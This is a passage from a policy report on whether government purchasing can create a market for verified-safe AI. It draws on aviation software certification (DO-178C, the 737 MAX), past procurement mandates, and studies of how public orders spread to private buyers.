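Schoemaker argues that rules on AI purchasing will run into the same problems as rules on cybersecurity. His first recommendation is to sort AI systems by risk and reserve audits for the most dangerous ones. He criticizes the 2024 White House guidance for having only two categories, systems that affect safety and systems that affect rights. Under those rules, an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line and an AI-controlled targeting device on a missile had to meet the same minimum standards. OMB has since replaced that guidance, but the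 new version has a single "high-impact" category, which hardly separates levels of risk any better.

He also wants the government to train its buyers before it enforces anything. The Pentagon made its cybersecurity requirements mandatory for contractors in 2017 but didn't set training requirements for its own staff until 2020. In the meantime, some officials sent contractors documents without the markings that show what to protect. Untrained staff buying verified-safe AI could easily accept a valid proof of the wrong property.

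Schoemaker prefers the auditing model that the government uses for cloud services. A private auditor examines the service and writes a report, and the government decides whether to approve it. He thinks this would suit AI because the auditor would have to examine only one product rather than a whole company. The argument is even stronger for a product with a machine-checked proof, because one laboratory could check the proof once on behalf of all agencies, while CMMC requires separate inspections of tens of thousands of companies.

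His last recommendation is that contracts require suppliers to report AI incidents and allow agencies to share the reports. Flaws in one AI system may appear in many others, because developers often build on the same models and data. The reports would also give agencies the near-miss figures they need to estimate whether a guarantee is worth its price.

The paper's weak point is its claim that cybersecurity purchasing rules worked. Schoemaker cites the worldwide adoption of NIST's cybersecurity framework, including by many private companies. But his own figures on contractors suggest that adopting a framework does not mean following it. Statistical studies provide better evidence on whether public purchasing changes private markets.

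### What separated the mandates that lasted

A mandate tends to fail when buyers can easily avoid it and the alternative is cheaper. The exemptions to the Ada mandate had this effect, and the deferral clause in the Common Criteria rule covered the same situation that ten of GAO's 18 agencies described. The rule on cryptographic modules became firmer when Congress removed the waiver. But a rule without exceptions works only if there are products to buy. If the Pentagon had insisted on A1 in 1985, its agencies could have bought only SCOMP. For the medicine depot, a reasonable compromise would be an exception that expires. Hospitals could buy unverified robots until two suppliers offered verified ones, and would have to record their reasons for each purchase.

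Slow evaluation is a bigger problem when products are replaced quickly. Suppose a supplier sells each version for 24 months and submits it for evaluation on the day of its release. If the evaluation takes 18 months, about the middle of the range for EAL4, agencies have six months to buy a certified version that is still current. If the supplier releases a new version every year, each version is replaced before it is certified. Starting the evaluation before release helps, and GAO found one supplier doing this.

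Machine-checked proofs could shorten this delay considerably. AI agents can often repair a proof within an hour of a change, as they did for xv6, and a computer can then check the result without reading any design documents. People would still argue about what words mean. Schaefer's evaluators spent months on what counted as an object under the system's control, and a depot's buyers could spend as long on what counts as touching a person. A government could avoid some of these arguments by publishing the formal specification, with worked examples, before it asks for offers. Schaefer regrets that the Orange Book dropped its own examples and that no experienced procurement officer was asked to review its wording.

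Demand from private customers may be the most important difference. Businesses wanted user accounts, security logs and good encryption, so suppliers could recover the cost of C2 and FIPS 140 from a large market. Few businesses wanted mandatory controls based on military clearances. By this test, a proof that a robot won't hit people has good prospects, because every warehouse has staff to protect. The government alone would have to pay for a guarantee that no other customer cares about.

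These explanations are hard to separate with so few cases. The mandates that lasted also required the least, so their success may only show that suppliers will do what they were nearly doing already. None of these programmes used purchasing alone to get many suppliers to deliver formal proofs.

Verification, one of the obstacles, now takes much less labor. Assuming the two xv6 researchers worked on nothing else, they and their AI agents verified nearly 50 lines per person per working day, compared with two to six in the 1980s. They also verified the code itself, which the Orange Book had treated as out of reach. But faster proofs wouldn't have saved the Digital Equipment monitor, because by 1990 it was a secure version of a product that few customers still wanted.

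The Pentagon's current work on formal methods will test this again, because Shull's draft also lets programmes start at a low assurance level and move up. The Orange Book expected suppliers to move up in the same way, but nearly all of them stopped at the second or third of six classes. NSA's post-quantum schedule gives a date for each step, so suppliers know when the next one will affect their sales. Shull's levels would be more likely to succeed if they had similar dates and if a few programmes committed from the start to buying at the top level.

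## Why aircraft buyers pay for certified software

Airlines pay for certified flight software because they can't legally carry passengers without it. No manufacturer can offer them a cheaper airliner with uncertified software, so they never have to decide whether certification is worth its price. Civil aviation is therefore good evidence that a law can create demand for safety, but weak evidence that purchasing can. Armed forces are more like a hospital buying depot robots, because they choose their own standards and can make exceptions.

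### How DO-178C works

Aircraft makers follow the DO-178C standard to show regulators that flight software does what it should. It dates from December 2011 and replaced the 1992 standard, DO-178B. The law requires a safe aircraft, and regulators accept DO-178C as one way to show that the software is good enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has similar guidance.

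Engineers first work out what would happen if a piece of software failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers have to meet. One objective is to show that the code matches the design.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 71 | 30 |
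| B | Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that an independent check is one done by somebody who did not produce the item. That person can be a colleague, so the rule is weaker than requiring the product to be sent to an outside laboratory.

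Tests must also be more thorough at higher levels. Suppose the software opens an engine's thrust reverser if the pilot has pulled a lever and either the wheels are turning or the landing gear is compressed. These three conditions have eight possible combinations. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code, which could take one test here. At level B, they must also cover both outcomes, opening the reverser and leaving it closed, which takes two. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes four.

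Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying. DO-178C therefore doesn't assign software a failure rate. Level A means that the developers checked the software very thoroughly, but not that anyone has calculated how likely it is to fail, so it lacks the quantitative guarantee that the definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires.

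### Replacing tests with proofs

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers use formal proof in place of some tests. In the reverser example, a proof would cover all eight combinations and every sensor value behind them.

Measuring how much of the code the tests ran makes no sense if there are no tests. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the four checks that replace it:

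- Every requirement has a proof, and the developers have justified each assumption behind it, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- The requirements specify an output for every input.
- No output depends on data that the designers didn't intend it to use.
- A reviewer has looked for code that serves no requirement.

People still have to do much of this work. A formal tool can confirm that the stated requirements cover every input, but it can't detect every forgotten requirement. Proofs are usually about source code, so developers must also show that the compiler preserved the proved property. They also still test the software on the real hardware.

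Airbus began using proofs in this way before DO-333 existed, and had to persuade regulators to accept them. Its engineers write down what each small function should do, as conditions on its inputs and outputs. They then write the function in the programming language C, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets the conditions. This "unit proof" replaced some of the testing of critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, by Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, reports that Airbus had to change only its detailed design and unit checks to introduce the method.

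Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier, but they don't say how much less. The saving depends on the share of proofs the tool can finish without help. Airbus and a French research institute spent years raising that share, and Correnson and Souyris (2017) give the result in the title of their talk, *From 80% to 99%*. For 1,000 properties, that increase would cut the number needing human help from 200 to ten.

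Engineers at the business-jet maker Dassault wanted to show that abnormal inputs couldn't break a few hundred assumptions built into its flight-control software, which came in units of about 50,000 lines. Doing this by hand took about a person-month for every release. Setting up the automatic analysis also took about a person-month, but the engineers could then rerun it for later releases with little work. The analysis saved no time on a single release, but over ten releases it would save about nine person-months, minus any time spent revising it after major changes.

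These are favourable accounts from people with a stake in the method. Moy worked for AdaCore, which sells verification tools, and Ledinot for Dassault. And Dassault used proof to replace human analysis rather than tests, so its figure doesn't measure the cost of proof against the cost of testing.

### What certification costs

The best-known estimate is that an avionics project can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all its other development work. Moy and Ledinot took this figure from a NASA call for research proposals. It is an upper limit for the older DO-178B standard and isn't broken down by software level.

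The extra cost of certification is smaller than this suggests, because any sensible developer would do some testing anyway. Suppose a project spends $1 million on design and coding. At the upper limit, verification would add $7 million, for a total of $8 million. If the same project without certification would have spent $1 million on testing, it would have cost $2 million, so certification makes the software four times as expensive.

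The most expensive kind of certification costs about as much as proof used to. The original proof of seL4, a verified microkernel, took about nine times as much work as writing the kernel. A developer who already needs that certification might therefore pay little or nothing extra for a proof, especially now that AI has made proofs cheaper. The increase is much larger for a developer who would otherwise run a few tests.

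There seems to be no reliable public breakdown of cost by level. Consultants offer percentages, but these depend heavily on how carefully the developer would have worked without the standard. The level can also change with the type of aircraft, according to AFuzion's *DO-178C Introduction White Paper*, so two estimates for the same function may not be comparable.

The number of objectives gives a rough idea of the cost. It rises from 26 at level D to 62 at level C, and then to only 71 at level A, which suggests that the biggest jump in cost is from D to C. But some objectives take far longer than others, and level A requires six times as many independent checks as level C, so the steps from C to B and B to A could still be expensive.

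### Regulation as the source of demand

*Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) explains that an airliner in the United States needs a type certificate, which the FAA grants when the manufacturer shows that the design meets the agency's airworthiness standards. A competitor that skipped the certification work on its flight software could charge less, but no airline could put its aircraft into service. The cost of certification is part of every airliner's price, so no manufacturer loses sales by paying it.

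In the medicine depot example, by contrast, the maker of unverified robots can legally sell them for $1 million, and a competitor selling verified robots has to persuade each hospital to pay $1.3 million. If one hospital insists on a proof, the first maker can sell to another hospital.

Certifying software can also add a smaller percentage to the price of an aircraft than to the price of a cheaper product. If certification added $100 million to the cost of developing a $50 million jet, and the maker sold 1,000 of them, each jet would cost an extra $100,000, or 0.2%. If 200 depots shared the cost of a £20 million proof, each would pay £100,000, adding 10% to the £1 million it spends on robots. These figures are invented, but few products are as expensive as an airliner, so most buyers of verified-safe AI would notice the premium more than an airline does.

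Airlines and manufacturers would still pay for some assurance even if the law didn't require it, because a crash can ruin them. Nobody can say how much they would pay, since there is no large market in uncertified airliners to compare with.

The law already required expensive evidence, and Airbus and Dassault used proofs where these provided it more cheaply, not because customers offered more for them. A government could similarly require AI suppliers to show a level of safety that would be very expensive to show by testing, and let them choose how to show it. This would also fit procurement rules that favour specifying performance over specifying a particular design.

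### Military buyers

Military aircraft don't need a civil type certificate. Each US service decides whether its own aircraft are airworthy, using a common Pentagon handbook of criteria that programmes can adapt to the aircraft. Military buyers often require DO-178C in their contracts anyway, because suppliers already know it and can reuse certified components. The countries that ordered the A400M also had it certified as a civil aircraft.

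Military buyers can also accept a known danger. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, engineers rate each remaining hazard by its severity and probability, and an official has to accept it formally. A programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, but only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one. This makes sense for a military, which may need an aircraft before every hazard can be fixed. But officials responsible for cost and schedule also help decide which risks are acceptable, and a hospital that wanted its robots quickly would have the same conflict of interest.

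Civil rules also have exceptions, but they can be harder to get. In 2022 Boeing was about to miss a legal deadline for certifying two new versions of its 737 without a modern crew-alerting system, and Congress had to pass a law to remove the deadline.

Some military aircraft contain proved software. In 1997, Lockheed Martin used SPARK, a programming language designed for formal proof, in control software for the C-130J transport, which the US military and Britain's Royal Air Force both bought. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems reports that BAE Systems has since used SPARK to prove critical properties of that software during maintenance. However, a supplier may choose proof to save itself work, as Airbus did, so such cases don't show how much a military buyer would pay for a proof.

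Britain's Ministry of Defence came closer to buying proofs. In 1991 it published an interim standard, Def Stan 00-55, which called for formal methods in safety-critical software for defence equipment. In 2004 it switched to a standard that let suppliers choose their methods and defend them in a safety case. A government buyer can therefore require formal methods, but the ministry moved to safety cases, which people who doubt the need for formal guarantees now propose for AI.

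### What certification missed on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that certified software can correctly implement a bad requirement. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS responded as its requirements specified.

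An attempt to prove that the code met those requirements would have succeeded. The mistakes were in the safety assessment, where Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted activation and counter it within seconds. It rated such an activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, and accepted a design that relied on one sensor. Boeing's later fix compares two sensors and lets MCAS act only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle.

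In verified-safe AI, this would be an error in both the world model and the specification. The model needed to include pilots who might be confused by several simultaneous alarms, and the specification needed to cover a faulty sensor. Either change might have exposed the problem before anyone flew the aircraft, but someone would have had to think of making it.

The wider record fits this diagnosis. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that implemented its requirements wrongly. They added that errors in systems in service tend to be in the requirements, not the code. This record is impressive, but it can't show how much of the credit belongs to the standard and how much to careful companies and backup systems.

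Assurance levels also give suppliers a reason to play down a danger, because a lower rating means less work. The FAA relies on manufacturers for much of the safety assessment, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. If a hospital requires the robots it buys to meet an assurance level, someone other than the supplier should decide which level applies.

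A regulator can at least stop everyone from using a faulty product. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months and has remained cautious with later versions. Certification of the MAX 10 resumed in October 2026 only after the agency ruled that an anomaly in the flight management system was not a safety risk (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 Certification After FMS Review*). A hospital that found a similar fault could suspend its own robots but not those in a private warehouse.

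### Machine learning in aircraft

The usual certification methods don't work well for neural networks. Nobody can trace one of a network's weights back to a written requirement. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either, because almost any input activates every part of the network to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. They work for three aerospace companies that want to certify such systems.

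EASA started by writing general guidance. The guidance sorts AI by how independently it works, from Level 1, which assists people, to Level 3, which may work with nobody present. These levels are separate from DO-178C's levels A to E. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the rules to particular parts of aviation. A draft concept paper from June 2026 covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA accepted comments on the draft until August (EASA, 2026).

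For its first approvals, EASA planned to accept machine learning only in functions below levels A and B, and only if the network learned from labelled examples before installation. Developers have to document where their data came from and show that it covers the conditions in which the system will operate. They must test the network on separate data, show that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output, and explain its output well enough for pilots and investigators. If they change the computer it runs on, they have to work out which evidence to redo.

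EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse a network might do on new data than in its tests. In the simplest case, if the network makes errors on a fraction $\hat e$ of $n$ random test cases that it has never seen, its true error rate $e$ satisfies, with 95% confidence,

$$e \;\le\; \hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 cases, the second term is about 1.2 percentage points. That could be good enough for a system that suggests a cruising altitude, but it is far from one failure in a billion hours. It also applies only if flights resemble the test data.

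The FAA began with individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network for a level D function, recommending cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the advice. Collins described the network, its training data, its intended operating conditions and its test results, and the FAA approved this kind of evidence as a means of compliance. The agency plans to start with networks that stop learning before they go into service. That would be difficult for AI suppliers who update their products every day.

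The two regulators hope to rely on a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation and set up a committee to draft this one in 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The standard is still a draft in early December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. The FAA also worries that the standard focuses on how developers build a network and doesn't adequately cover how the finished network performs.

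At least one AI system has been approved for use in aircraft. In December 2025 Brazil's aviation regulator, Anac (2025), issued special conditions for AI, including neural networks, when it approved Embraer's system for warning pilots that they may run off the end of the runway. EASA approved Embraer's runway warning system for the E2 airliner in July 2026, according to *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (Donald, 2026). Donald refers to "predictive algorithms", not machine learning, so it isn't clear whether EASA treated the system as AI. But Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had named runway warnings as the likely first case.

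All of these systems advise a pilot. A depot robot that could kill a worker would probably belong at level B if it were part of an aircraft, and aviation has no agreed way to certify machine learning at that level. Formal proof might eventually provide one, since researchers have already proved properties of small collision-avoidance networks. But Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal proof among the methods EASA is still exploring, so a supplier can't yet count on a proof about a neural network to replace any particular test, as it could with a proof about conventional code under DO-333.

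## Whether public demand changes what private buyers get

Public purchasing has changed private markets before, mainly where the government was a large customer or where suppliers could give every buyer the improvement at almost no cost. Governments provide only a small part of leading AI developers' revenue, so they have little influence over general-purpose models. They have more influence in fields such as defence and public hospitals, and over safeguards that cost little to add to every copy of a product.

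### How a public order could reach private buyers

Public orders can help private buyers most directly by paying for development. Once public depots have covered the cost of a proof, the supplier can sell the same robots to private warehouses without recovering that money again. *Technological Content of Government Demand* describes a version of this as the main argument for using public purchasing to encourage innovation, since a larger market makes research more worthwhile. But a supplier with no competitors can keep the saving and charge warehouses whatever the guarantee is worth to them. Private buyers gain more if the public contract requires the supplier to publish the proof or license it for a fixed fee.

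Public orders can also lower the cost of each unit, because manufacturers get better at making something as they make more of it. They can also settle which standard everyone uses. Warehouse operators may not want verified robots if few engineers know how to maintain a world model, and engineers may not learn while few operators want the robots. A large public order gives engineers a reason to learn. According to the Economics Observatory's *Is public procurement the missing lever for UK industrial strategy?*, a first public contract can be worth more to a firm than another research grant, because it makes the firm credible to investors and customers.

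However, the supplier may build a separate version for the government. Suppose the guarantee makes robots slower, so that each private customer would pay £10,000 a year less for them. Keeping a second version costs the supplier £1 million a year. With 50 private customers, selling the verified version to everyone loses only £500,000 a year, so the supplier would do that. With 1,000 private customers it would lose £10 million, so private customers would get the unverified version. In general, a supplier keeps a single version if

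$$m\,c < F,$$

where $m$ is the number of private customers, $c$ is what the guarantee costs the supplier in lower revenue or higher expenses for each of them, and $F$ is the cost of a second version. A government that is a small customer can therefore still change the whole market if $c$ is close to zero.

Public demand can also crowd out private buyers. If only a few specialists can write world models and the government hires most of them, private firms will have to pay more or wait for more to be trained. Private customers may also decide that the government is already doing enough. A fixed standard can lower quality too, because suppliers that would have far exceeded it may now aim just above it.

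### Green buildings in California

The strongest study of how private buyers respond concerns buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private certification scheme that awards points for features ranging from bicycle racks to cleaning up polluted land. These policies placed no obligation on private developers. Simcoe and Toffel asked whether private developers in those cities still registered more buildings for LEED between 2001 and 2008.

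The cities that adopted these policies were larger, richer and more environmentally minded than the rest, so comparing them with all other cities would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel therefore grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, which they used as a sign of green preferences. They compared adopting cities only with non-adopting cities in the same group, and dropped any city without a counterpart, including Los Angeles and San Francisco. The remaining 26 adopters and 180 comparison cities were also similar in income, education and number of solar installations.

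The adopting cities had 2.1 more private registrations a year, an increase of about 30%. Cities that bordered an adopter had 12% more than their own comparison group. This helps rule out the explanation that adopting cities also made planning permission easier for green private projects, because a city can't do that for its neighbours.

Simcoe and Toffel think the policies worked mainly by giving architects, engineers and contractors a reason to learn the standard. The number who passed the LEED exam rose by 10% in neighbouring cities and by 22% in adopting cities, though the second estimate is less certain. To check whether these professionals affected developers, Simcoe and Toffel looked at policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away. A policy that far away should affect local developers only by leading architects who also work locally to learn the standard. Where such policies had increased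 the supply of trained professionals, private developers registered more buildings. Each private registration also led about three more professionals to qualify.

They found little support for two other explanations. One was that the policies made people aware of LEED, which should have produced a larger effect in greener cities. The other was that the policies lowered existing suppliers' prices, which should have produced a larger effect in small cities with little competition. The effect was not larger in either group of cities.

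The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Simcoe and Toffel followed the same cities before and after they adopted the policies, the increase in adopting cities was no longer statistically significant, but the increase in neighbouring cities was significant. Professionals in the neighbouring cities had also started to qualify faster before the policies took effect. Matching also can't remove unmeasured differences between cities.

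Buildings were also a favourable case. Governments accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction. Certified buildings earned 3% to 5% higher rents, while the extra design and paperwork cost only about $30,000 for a typical project. LEED was new enough that suppliers were still deciding whether to learn it. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government's share is small, the buyer gains little directly, or the technology is mature. Verified-safe AI is not mature, but the government's share of a general-purpose model supplier's sales would be too small.

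Simcoe and Toffel also cite a 2010 study by Kenneth Corts of government vehicles that could run on petrol or ethanol. When governments bought more of these vehicles, local filling stations sold more ethanol, which private drivers could then use too. The equivalent for AI might be laboratories that check proofs, which any customer could hire once public orders had helped them get started.

### Contracts, patents and research

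Belenzon and Cioaca (2022) measured whether public contracts lead firms to do more research. They matched $5.9 trillion of US government contracts from 1980–2015 with 4,520 publicly traded firms. Firms that win more contracts may already be better at research, so the researchers used changes in funding that individual firms didn't control, such as windfalls to an agency from the congressional budget process. Research and development contracts led firms to publish more scientific papers. The effect was stronger in larger firms and where the private market gave firms little reason to do risky research.

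Staffing can also affect what a government gets from a contract. Giuffrida and Raiteri (2022) used unexpected changes in retirements to estimate the effect of contracting officers' workload. With the budget and the number of purchases unchanged, one more officer raised a research contract's chance of leading to a patent by 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that overworked officers have too little time for important specifications and so give suppliers worse guidance. A government that wants good guarantees might therefore get more from hiring people to write specifications than from paying a higher price.

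*Innovation for hire* is less encouraging. It reports that firms with more federal business spend more on research, but no more per dollar of government contracts than per dollar of private ones. These studies measure papers, patents and spending, so they can't show whether private customers got better products. The historical cases address that question more directly, but they have no comparison group.

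### Early integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, but private customers were sceptical. IBM, then every major semiconductor company's largest private customer, decided not to use integrated circuits in its next series of computers. But NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) gives the sales that followed.

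| Year | Total US sales | Bought by the federal government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The government kept buying more, but private customers increased their purchases much faster. By 1978 its share was down to 10%, according to Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*. (Estimates for individual years vary. For 1965, Slomovic has 72% and Mowery 55%.)

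Prices fell quickly over the same period. The Apollo computer programme used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total, according to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many circuits had at first cost more than $100, but industrial customers could now buy some simple ones for a dollar.

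Mowery attributes much of the fall in costs to experience with military orders. Each doubling of total output cut the cost of these early devices by 20% to 30%. If the cut is a fraction $r$, the cost after $k$ doublings is

$$C_k = C_0(1-r)^k.$$

If the price falls 30% with each doubling of output, cutting it to a tenth takes about six and a half doublings, or 90 times the original output. If it falls 20%, the same cut takes about 1,300 times the original output. Public orders could increase the output of circuits that much because it started from almost nothing. A government could hardly order 90 times as many proofs of robot safety, but it may not have to, since AI is already making software proofs much cheaper.

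The military also helped in ways an ordinary buyer wouldn't. In the 1950s it paid about twice the private price for semiconductor devices. It bought from new firms and made suppliers share enough of their designs for a second company to produce an identical part. This "second source" rule protected the military if one supplier failed, and it also spread knowledge through the industry. A buyer of verified-safe AI could try a similar rule that requires a supplier to give a competitor its world model and specification.

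Other things were changing too. A 1956 antitrust settlement led AT&T, which held the most important semiconductor patents, to license them to everyone at nominal rates. The government paid for nearly a quarter of the industry's research in the late 1950s, though little of Kilby's. Computer makers increasingly needed smaller and more reliable parts. Slomovic finds it plausible that the industry would have appeared anyway and that public money brought it forward by a few years at most. But she thinks it is impossible to separate cause and effect completely, because better circuits created new uses, which created demand for better circuits.

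The same industry later showed that suppliers may turn away a public buyer with a small share of the market. By 1979 the military was buying only 10% of US semiconductors. It wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and it expected suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Commercial chipmakers increasingly turned down this work, and military chips fell behind civilian ones.

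Around 1980, the Pentagon started a programme to develop very fast military chips. It planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years, but spent nearly $900 million over ten. Intel refused to take part, partly because security rules might have kept it from selling the results commercially. The contractors produced working chips, but in 1988 Slomovic found only one system, the F-111D jet, that was getting new circuit cards that used them. Mowery concludes that the programme failed to meet its objectives because the government had little influence over a market that commercial products dominated.

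### Airbags in government cars

In the early 1980s, US carmakers were resisting rules that would have led them to install airbags. GSA ordered 5,000 Ford Tempo sedans with driver airbags, and the road safety agency NHTSA paid the extra cost, which GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) estimated at $1,050 per car, or about $5 million in all. When Ford delivered the cars, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to everyone and private companies to buy them for their fleets (Dole (1985), in *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*).

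The cars provided useful experience with airbags. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) covers these cars, some later government purchases and 539 police cars fitted with airbags. Together they had been driven about 315 million miles, and their airbags had inflated in 167 crashes, with no known severe injury to a driver. Two airbags went off in parked cars, which led to design changes. GAO had warned that the fleet would be too small to measure how many injuries airbags prevented, but expected it to show whether manufacturers could produce airbags and drivers would accept them.

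Airbags then spread fast. The three large Detroit carmakers sold just over 400,000 cars with them in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. The government's purchase probably contributed only a little to this growth. *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) describes several stronger influences. In July 1984, before GSA received its cars, Dole had issued a rule requiring some form of automatic protection in 10% of 1987 models and all 1990 models. Manufacturers could comply with automatic seat belts, which were cheaper, but many drivers disliked them. The share of car buyers who ranked safety first also rose, from less than a tenth in the 1980s to about a third in the late 1990s. Mercedes started offering airbags in 1984, and in 1991 Congress made them compulsory.

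The 5,000 Tempos were about 0.05% of the cars Americans bought in a year, far too few to pay for a new production line, but they were valuable as a trial. A government could similarly use a few dozen depots to collect the data on near misses and model failures that private warehouse operators would want before paying for verified robots.

### Energy-saving computers

In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star, a label for computers and monitors that switched to a low-power mode when idle. Laptops already did this to save their batteries. Desktop manufacturers told the EPA that the main obstacle was a lack of demand, according to ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012). One developer had proposed a low-power mode, but the marketing department said it wasn't worth the trouble.

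In April 1993, President Clinton's *Executive Order 12845* (Federal Register, 1993) gave federal agencies 180 days to start buying only Energy Star computers, monitors and printers. The order described the federal government as the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment. Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues recall in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* that manufacturers had paid little attention to the label until then and joined "almost overnight". By the end of 1994 every major manufacturer was taking part, with more than 2,000 qualifying models.

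This is the clearest of the three cases because the change came very soon after the order and private customers got the same machines. But it doesn't show that a government can create a market by paying more, since the order let agencies buy other computers if the price difference was significant. Some manufacturers would probably have joined anyway, because the technology existed and the label was already a year old.

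The costs were also tiny. A later order, in 2001, told agencies to buy equipment that used little power when switched off. Harris and colleagues estimate that the necessary redesign typically cost between nothing and $1 per device, and they found no systematic difference in shop prices. Manufacturers would not keep making the old version for other buyers to save a dollar. Harris and colleagues predicted that after five years the order would save federal agencies 230 gigawatt-hours a year and all US consumers nearly 4,000, about 17 times as much. Staff of the federal programme helped make this forecast, so it is better evidence of what they hoped for than of what happened.

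### The government's share of the AI market

No public figure shows how much US agencies spend on AI models, but the best-known contracts give a rough idea. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was for two years, so if the Pentagon had spent the full amount evenly, it would have paid Anthropic $100 million a year. That is 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue, which the company said in February 2026 was running at an annual rate of $14 billion. The civilian deal was worth even less, since two million federal employees at $1 per user would have brought in $2 million.

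The military's share of the semiconductor market was more than ten times as large when chipmakers began turning away its special orders. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract term fits this pattern. But the comparison leaves out the Pentagon's power to restrict what its contractors use, which means a supplier that refuses its terms may also lose private business.

The public share could grow. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology of all kinds. If it had spent 2% of that with Anthropic, on top of the company's other revenue at February's annual rate, it would have provided an eighth of the total. That might be enough to make a supplier consider the government's requirements, but other customers would still decide what most of its products looked like.

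Public buyers matter much more in some narrower markets. Armed forces are almost the only customers for software that controls weapons. Governments also run most air traffic control, tax collection and benefit systems. In Britain the health service is the main customer for hospital equipment, so it could probably persuade a maker of depot robots to verify all the robots the company sells to hospitals. Whether private warehouses would then get verified robots depends on how similar their robots are to the hospitals' robots. Hospital depots and private pharmacies handle much the same boxes, but a proof for a weapons system may have no private customers.

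Even a small customer can have some effect if the safeguard costs little to extend. A verified enclosure that keeps a model away from patient records is a good candidate, because the supplier pays for the proof once, copying the software costs almost nothing, and the xv6 work suggests that verification need not slow the software down. Banks and law firms also have records to protect, so they might want the same enclosure. A mild optimizer is less likely to reach private buyers. If it gives up much of the value that other customers pay for, the supplier will keep a separate version for the government, as GSA's special contract terms already encourage suppliers to do.

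### Buying together

Governments could increase their share by pooling their orders. Suppose several US states want the same verified system for handling benefit claims. The shared proof costs $20 million, and adapting it to each state's rules costs another $300,000. If five states joined, each would pay $4.3 million, and if 40 joined, each would pay $800,000. States already have part of what they would need in the shared purchasing platform that Kim and Kesari describe.

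The main difficulty is that each state would rather join late, because a latecomer may get the proof for little more than $300,000 once others have paid for it. If every state waits, nobody pays for it. One solution is an agreement that binds its members only if enough states sign. With a minimum of 20 signatories, no state would risk paying more than $1.3 million, and a state that held back might prevent the purchase.

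States would also have to agree on a specification. Their benefit rules differ, and if each state adds its own exceptions, the supplier may have to write 40 proofs. The states could share proofs of properties that don't depend on local rules, such as that no claimant can see another's file, and test the rest separately.

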